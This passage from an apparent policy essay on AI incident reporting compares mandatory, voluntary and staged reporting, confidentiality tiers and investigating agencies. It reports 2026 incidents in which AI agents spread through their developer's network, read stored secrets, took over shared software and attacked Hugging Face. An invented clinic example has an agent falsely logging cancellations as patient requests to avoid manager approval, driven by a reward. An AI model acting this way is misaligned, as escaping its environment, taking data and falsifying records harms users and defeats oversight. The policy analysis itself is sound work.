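This agreement was in force during the events of July 2026, yet Anthropic says it searched its records because of OpenAI's public statement. OpenAI had identified its own agents only the day before, so it had little time to send a private warning about the break-in.

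Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If six companies each had an independent 5% chance of leaking a report, the chance that at least one leaked it would be about 26%. But limiting disclosure to a small group leaves out others who need the warning, such as small developers and companies that run open-weight models. Ransbotham and Mitra point out that poorer or less sophisticated groups may suffer more from decisions about disclosure.

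A confidential report to a regulator carries the least risk, because attackers learn nothing from it unless somebody leaks or steals it. A theft could be very damaging, though, since a regulator might hold details of many unfixed flaws. Kolt and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies could each receive the reports in their own field. They propose this because of the agencies' expertise, but it would also reduce what a single theft could expose.

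Regulators can limit the damage further by not collecting what they don't need. The brief descriptions that California's law requires wouldn't be much use to a thief, and developers can keep the full logs until an investigator asks for them.

Leaving the details with the developer also carries some risk. In July, OpenAI's agents read many of the company's stored secrets. Agents that can reach their developer's incident records could learn which of their methods the staff have noticed.

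## What makes a reporting system useful?

A government that sets up a reporting system has to decide whether companies must report, which events the system covers, what reports should include about causes, who investigates and who may read the reports. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compare how nine US industries made these choices, from aviation and nuclear power to dams and pesticides.

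Researchers found that few reporting systems both help an industry learn from failures and hold the responsible companies to account. An engineer who expects her report to lead to a fine probably won't volunteer it. A government that wants both learning and accountability may therefore need two separate systems.

### Mandatory or voluntary?

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which pilots use voluntarily and which has received more than 2 million reports. The US rail regulator copied the system, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of the country's 800 railway companies took part. Some of those companies withdrew because they thought the rail system didn't work.

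Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing than the railways to take part in voluntary reporting. Competition makes developers reluctant to share information, and harm from general-purpose AI can occur in almost any industry. Labour unions help run some of the other voluntary aviation programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions.

Requiring reports by law produces more of them. By one estimate, device manufacturers who had to report filed 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database. A legal requirement may also make companies more careful. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, found that consumers made an average of 10.1% fewer complaints about identity theft when states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general.

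Companies also used gaps in those laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies there didn't report a theft even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, want a hybrid system with three channels:

- Organisations would have to report certain incidents.
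- Individuals and groups could voluntarily report incidents that the mandatory rules didn't cover.
- Members of the public, journalists and watchdogs would have a simple channel of their own.

A central authority would set minimum requirements for all three, so that analysts could compare reports from different industries. CSET points to healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. Mitchell (2025) reported in *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks* that the centre has continued to push for a legal duty to report incidents.

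The hybrid seems right for unpredicted failures, because users often notice them first and developers hold most of the evidence. The main danger is duplicate reporting requirements. Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents. A company shouldn't have to work out which form to send to which office during an emergency.

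Voluntary efforts to set up incident reporting had made little progress when California's law took effect in 2026. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, looked at whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks for reporting serious incidents. It found none, though the companies may have had unpublished ones. OpenAI told the institute that it could quickly return to an earlier model worldwide, as it had done to undo GPT-4o's flattery. That ability is valuable, but it isn't a way to warn others about a failure.

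### Harm, near misses and surprises

Wei and Heim cite a study in which 82% of the safety incidents that hospital staff reported did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. By another estimate, near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If AI is at all similar, a reporting system that accepts only reports of harm will miss most of the evidence.

People disagree about whether companies should have to report near misses. According to Sidhu and colleagues, CSET's researchers favour mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses, however minor. Wei and Heim observe that other industries mostly make such reports voluntary, and that experts agree nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

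The Frontier Model Forum, which represents several of the largest developers, also prefers voluntary channels. In a May 2026 brief, it argues that broad reporting duties would make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones. It also argues that companies might share fewer early warnings with each other if sharing one could trigger a legal duty to report it. The Forum wants precise definitions, written with help from the companies that must report.

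The Forum's members obviously benefit from narrow duties, but the worry about sharing is reasonable. Legislators could reduce it by promising not to use a developer's warning to other developers as grounds for a penalty. The case for relying on voluntary channels is weaker. The Forum's members already had a voluntary channel in June 2026, when OpenAI's staff saw agents moving through the company's network, but the staff thought the alert was unimportant and so had no reason to warn anyone.

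A list of reportable behaviours would miss failures that nobody had thought of. An open clause could require developers to report any surprising behaviour, but companies would argue about what counts as surprising. Carmakers made similar arguments when the US car regulator's rules were vague. Wei and Heim describe how manufacturers denied that defects existed or were related to safety, and how one later recalled its cars for the problem the regulator had identified.

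Tying an open clause to what the company does could make it more precise. For example, a developer might have to report whenever it shuts down or restricts a system because a model behaved in a way that none of its tests covered. OpenAI took its shared software offline in early July 2026 because agents had taken control of it. Under such a rule with a 24-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the shutdown several days before the attack on Hugging Face.

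This rule would still not have covered the June alert, because the staff let the test continue. It would also give companies a reason not to shut anything down. A promise not to punish whoever reports would help reduce that incentive. Legislators could also keep a short list of behaviours that companies must report regardless of how they respond, such as an agent leaving its permitted environment.

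Two years after its launch, the AI Incident Database had a backlog of "issues", or reports that didn't meet its definition of an incident, according to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022). The people who run the database created a separate tier for issues, which they treat as notices that an incident is likely unless someone acts. They also defined "variants", which are repeats of a known incident with the same systems, causes and kind of harm.

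A government could use the same tiers to keep the work manageable. Bommasani and colleagues suggest asking for more supporting documents when an incident is more severe. A near miss might then need only a few lines, and a variant of an incident already reported might need only a count and a reference to the first report.

### What the forms ask about causes

The OECD's template has the most detailed published list of questions. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, began with 88 possible questions from four existing frameworks and kept 29. Only seven are compulsory. One of these is how the AI system relates to the incident, and the person reporting can choose one or more of six answers:

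- it directly caused the incident
- it contributed to the incident
- it failed to act when it should have
- people relied on it too much or deliberately misused it
- someone made a mistake in developing, operating or using it
- it worked as intended but broke the law

People can also write in another answer, but the list has no box for "unknown", which is often the only honest answer in the first days after a surprising failure. The name and version of the system are optional, so a report could be complete without identifying the model. Perset and colleagues want anyone to be able to report, and a member of the public may not know the version. But they suggest that authorities could ask more of people with privileged access. Developers, at least, should have to give the version.

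The three templates differ most in how much they expect people to know about the cause at the start. Sidhu and colleagues are the source for the Commission's questions and for most of CSET's:

| | OECD | CSET | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the cause | The six links above, plus optional questions about the training data, the model, interactions between AI systems and how to reproduce the incident | Detailed categories from the first report | "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" |
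| Technical details | Name and version, both optional | System cards, model cards and descriptions of the training data | Product identification numbers and software versions |
| When to give a definite cause | No separate stage | No separate stage, but investigators would look for facts that nobody could see at first | In the final report |

The Commission's open questions suit unfamiliar failures because the answers don't have to fit existing categories. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance can produce useless answers unless a formal investigation follows. Answers in fixed categories are easier to count, but the categories work badly for new kinds of failure. Frase and Dixon, in *AI Incident Collection*, compare incident reporting to an observational study of AI in use and recommend collecting both open-ended and categorical data.

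A report could explain a failure, flag it for investigation, or help officials find patterns, such as more harm from models without a certain safeguard. Each purpose requires different information, and Sidhu and colleagues leave open which purposes reports should serve.

One template divides reporting into initial, follow-up and final reports, which share a reference number. The initial report describes what the system did, without explaining it. A separate question covers suspected causes, and "unknown" is one of the possible answers. People also mark important dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown.

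For unpredicted failures, it seems best to let developers report what happened before they have to explain it. A developer that has to explain a surprising failure on the first day can only guess, and the guess may determine which official reads the report. Mislabeling the failure can also hide the danger, as it did at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

### One failure in four reports

An invented example shows what people can learn at each stage. A small company sells an AI agent that manages appointments for medical clinics and runs on a large developer's model. One morning, patients arrive at a clinic for appointments that the agent has cancelled. The agent recorded that the patients had asked to cancel, but none of them had.

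| Report | What people know | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| After 24 hours | The agent falsely cancelled 43 appointments at one clinic. The report gives the versions of the agent and the model. Staff suspect a fault in the calendar software. | The clinic can phone its patients and turn off cancellations. Both companies can stop deleting logs. |
| After 72 hours | The logs show 2,100 false cancellations at 60 clinics, all since the developer updated the model nine days earlier. | The small company can go back to the old model. The developer can warn its other customers, including one that takes hotel bookings. |
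| After 15 days | In tests, the new model makes false cancellations in 31 of 1,000 cases and the old model in none. It happens only when two people have the same slot. The developer suspects a reward for resolving conflicts between bookings. | Other developers can run the same test on their own models. The regulator can ask for the training records. |
| Final report, after three months | The developer retrains the model without the reward, and false cancellations fall to 1 in 1,000. The agent chose "patient request" because any other reason needed a manager's approval. | Other developers can check for similar rewards. The small company can require approval for every cancellation. |

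The staff's first guess was wrong, but it did little damage because they marked it as a guess and listed the versions. By the third day, someone could use the versions to connect the clinics. If the form had required a definite cause, the staff would probably have blamed the calendar, and an official might have filed the report with ordinary software faults.

The hotel company could protect its guests after 72 hours, before anyone knew the cause. The final report mattered more for future models, because a developer that only restored the old version might use the same reward again. The report also revealed a second cause in the agent's design, which the large developer could not have fixed by retraining.

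The 24-hour report contained the least information but was the most urgent, because companies learned from it that they needed to save their logs. Without it, a developer that deletes logs after 30 days might have lost its records of the earliest cases long before the final report.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already uses staged reporting. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. This answers one of the Frontier Model Forum's main objections, that early deadlines produce unreliable reports if they are based on the assumption that a company has already found the root cause.

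But the final deadline runs from the day the company resolves the incident, so a company that never finds the cause could keep sending short updates indefinitely. A regulator could prevent this by bringing in outside investigators after a few months without progress.

### Who may read each report?

In the clinic example, the public needs to know which product failed, what it did and how to check an appointment. Other developers need the test that revealed the failure. The regulator may need the logs and the details of the reward, which contain patients' data and trade secrets.

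The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a reporting hub with tiered access. A federal agency, probably the US standards institute NIST, would run it. Companies, researchers and the public could send reports, but only government agencies could see sensitive details of AI systems.

Confidentiality can bring in more reports. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if nobody could obtain the reports for a lawsuit. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which would make every later stage of an investigation harder.

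Full anonymity, however, prevents follow-up questions. If the clinic had reported anonymously, nobody could have asked it for the agent's logs. In a confidential system, staff can ask because they know who filed the report, but they don't tell anyone else. Anonymous reports are still worth accepting from employees who fear for their jobs and wouldn't report otherwise.

### Who reads the reports?

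Reports are useful only if someone can act on them, as the Frontier Model Forum also argues. It recommends that institutions build their ability to respond while they introduce reporting duties. The existing public databases are poor models for this kind of system because, according to CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, they depend on volunteers and irregular donations.

AI may also greatly increase the number of reports. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents could help collect information about incidents and file reports. This could reveal failures that the developer can't see, but the paper also proposes filters to stop large numbers of spurious reports.

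Suppose an agency receives 300,000 reports a year, of which 20 describe a new and serious kind of failure. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take 50,000 hours a year, the work of about 28 full-time staff. A government could afford that, but people who read thousands of trivial reports in a row may stop paying attention.

The agency could use software to screen the reports first. If the software catches 90% of the important reports and wrongly flags 2% of the others, the staff would receive 18 important reports and about 6,000 trivial ones. One person could read them all in a year, but only about one in 330 would matter, and the agency would miss two serious failures.

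If an agency sorts new reports with software that learned from earlier ones, the software is most likely to overlook a failure unlike any it was trained on, which is the kind the agency is looking for. The agency could also pick out reports that don't resemble any earlier report, though many of those would turn out to be nonsense.

Staff need technical skill as well as time. In the clinic example, an official would have to know that a reward can change a model's behaviour in situations the developer never considered. Otherwise, she might accept "we updated the model and fixed the problem" as a final explanation.

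She would also need the power to demand evidence. Ortega would let a government agency see relevant documents and test results, try the model extensively and get some access to its internals. If the failure was still causing harm, the agency could also coordinate an emergency effort to contain it.

The evidence may not exist, though. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that only six clearly described a way for people to report problems. Only two, Microsoft and NVIDIA, clearly described a way to trace their models' outputs or use after release. The others may do more than they publish, but if they don't, a regulator could demand the records of the false cancellations and find that the developer never kept them.

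A regulator may also avoid asking for incident reports because, as Wei and Heim point out, a large number of them can make it look bad. An agency that doesn't regulate the industry has less reason to avoid reports and may find it easier to win people's trust, but it usually can't force a company to change anything.

### Who investigates?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes that an independent agency investigate serious AI incidents, because people may not be able to see important facts when they first report one. The agency would look for root causes and recommend improvements, much as the US National Transportation Safety Board does for transport accidents.

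The NTSB can't punish anyone, but companies still have a reason to cooperate with its investigations. According to Wei and Heim, it lets outside experts and the parties involved take part, and they join partly to get information about the accident. An AI developer might cooperate for the same reason if the failure began in another company's product.

Ortega prefers an agency that can also order developers to make improvements, which would be faster than waiting for them to follow advice. In the clinic example, the agency could make developers test for false cancellations before releasing another scheduling agent.

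However, such an agency would sometimes have to investigate its own mistakes. The NTSB avoids this problem because it is separate from the aviation regulator. An AI agency that had approved a developer's safety measures might be slow to conclude that those measures caused the next failure. Two agencies would cost more, but they could check each other.

Either kind of agency could have reviewed the Hugging Face break-in more independently than the outside researchers did, because OpenAI couldn't have limited the agency's questions or edited its report.

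An agency couldn't investigate everything, so it would need a rule for choosing cases. If it chose only by the amount of harm, it would leave out the clinic example, where nobody died, and most of the break-ins of 2026. The agency could reserve some investigations for failures that are new or hard to explain, even if they have done little damage so far.

### Can people control what they can see?

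In their 2018 paper *Seeing without Knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued that making a system transparent doesn't ensure that people understand it, and that people who do understand it may still be unable to control it.

AI models are a good example of the first problem, because someone can see every number in a model and still not know what it will do. More documents don't necessarily help either, because hundreds of pages of informative test results may still not cover the failure that will matter.

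The second problem is that people can have all the information they need and still be unable to act on it. A patient who reads the final report on the false cancellations may understand exactly what went wrong, but she can't retrain the model, and she may have no other clinic nearby. Publishing the report could even leave her worse off if officials then hold her responsible for avoiding the product.

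Supporters of disclosure can reply that it was always meant to work alongside other measures. A regulator needs information to order a recall, a court needs it to decide who should pay compensation, and a business needs it to choose a safer supplier. The data-breach laws that Kesari studied fit this view, because companies had to report to attorneys general, who could take them to court.

Ananny and Crawford's criticism therefore applies most strongly to rules that require a company to publish documents but give nobody the power to act on them. It also applies when someone has that power but doesn't use it, as happened with the aviation regulator after the first 737 MAX crash.
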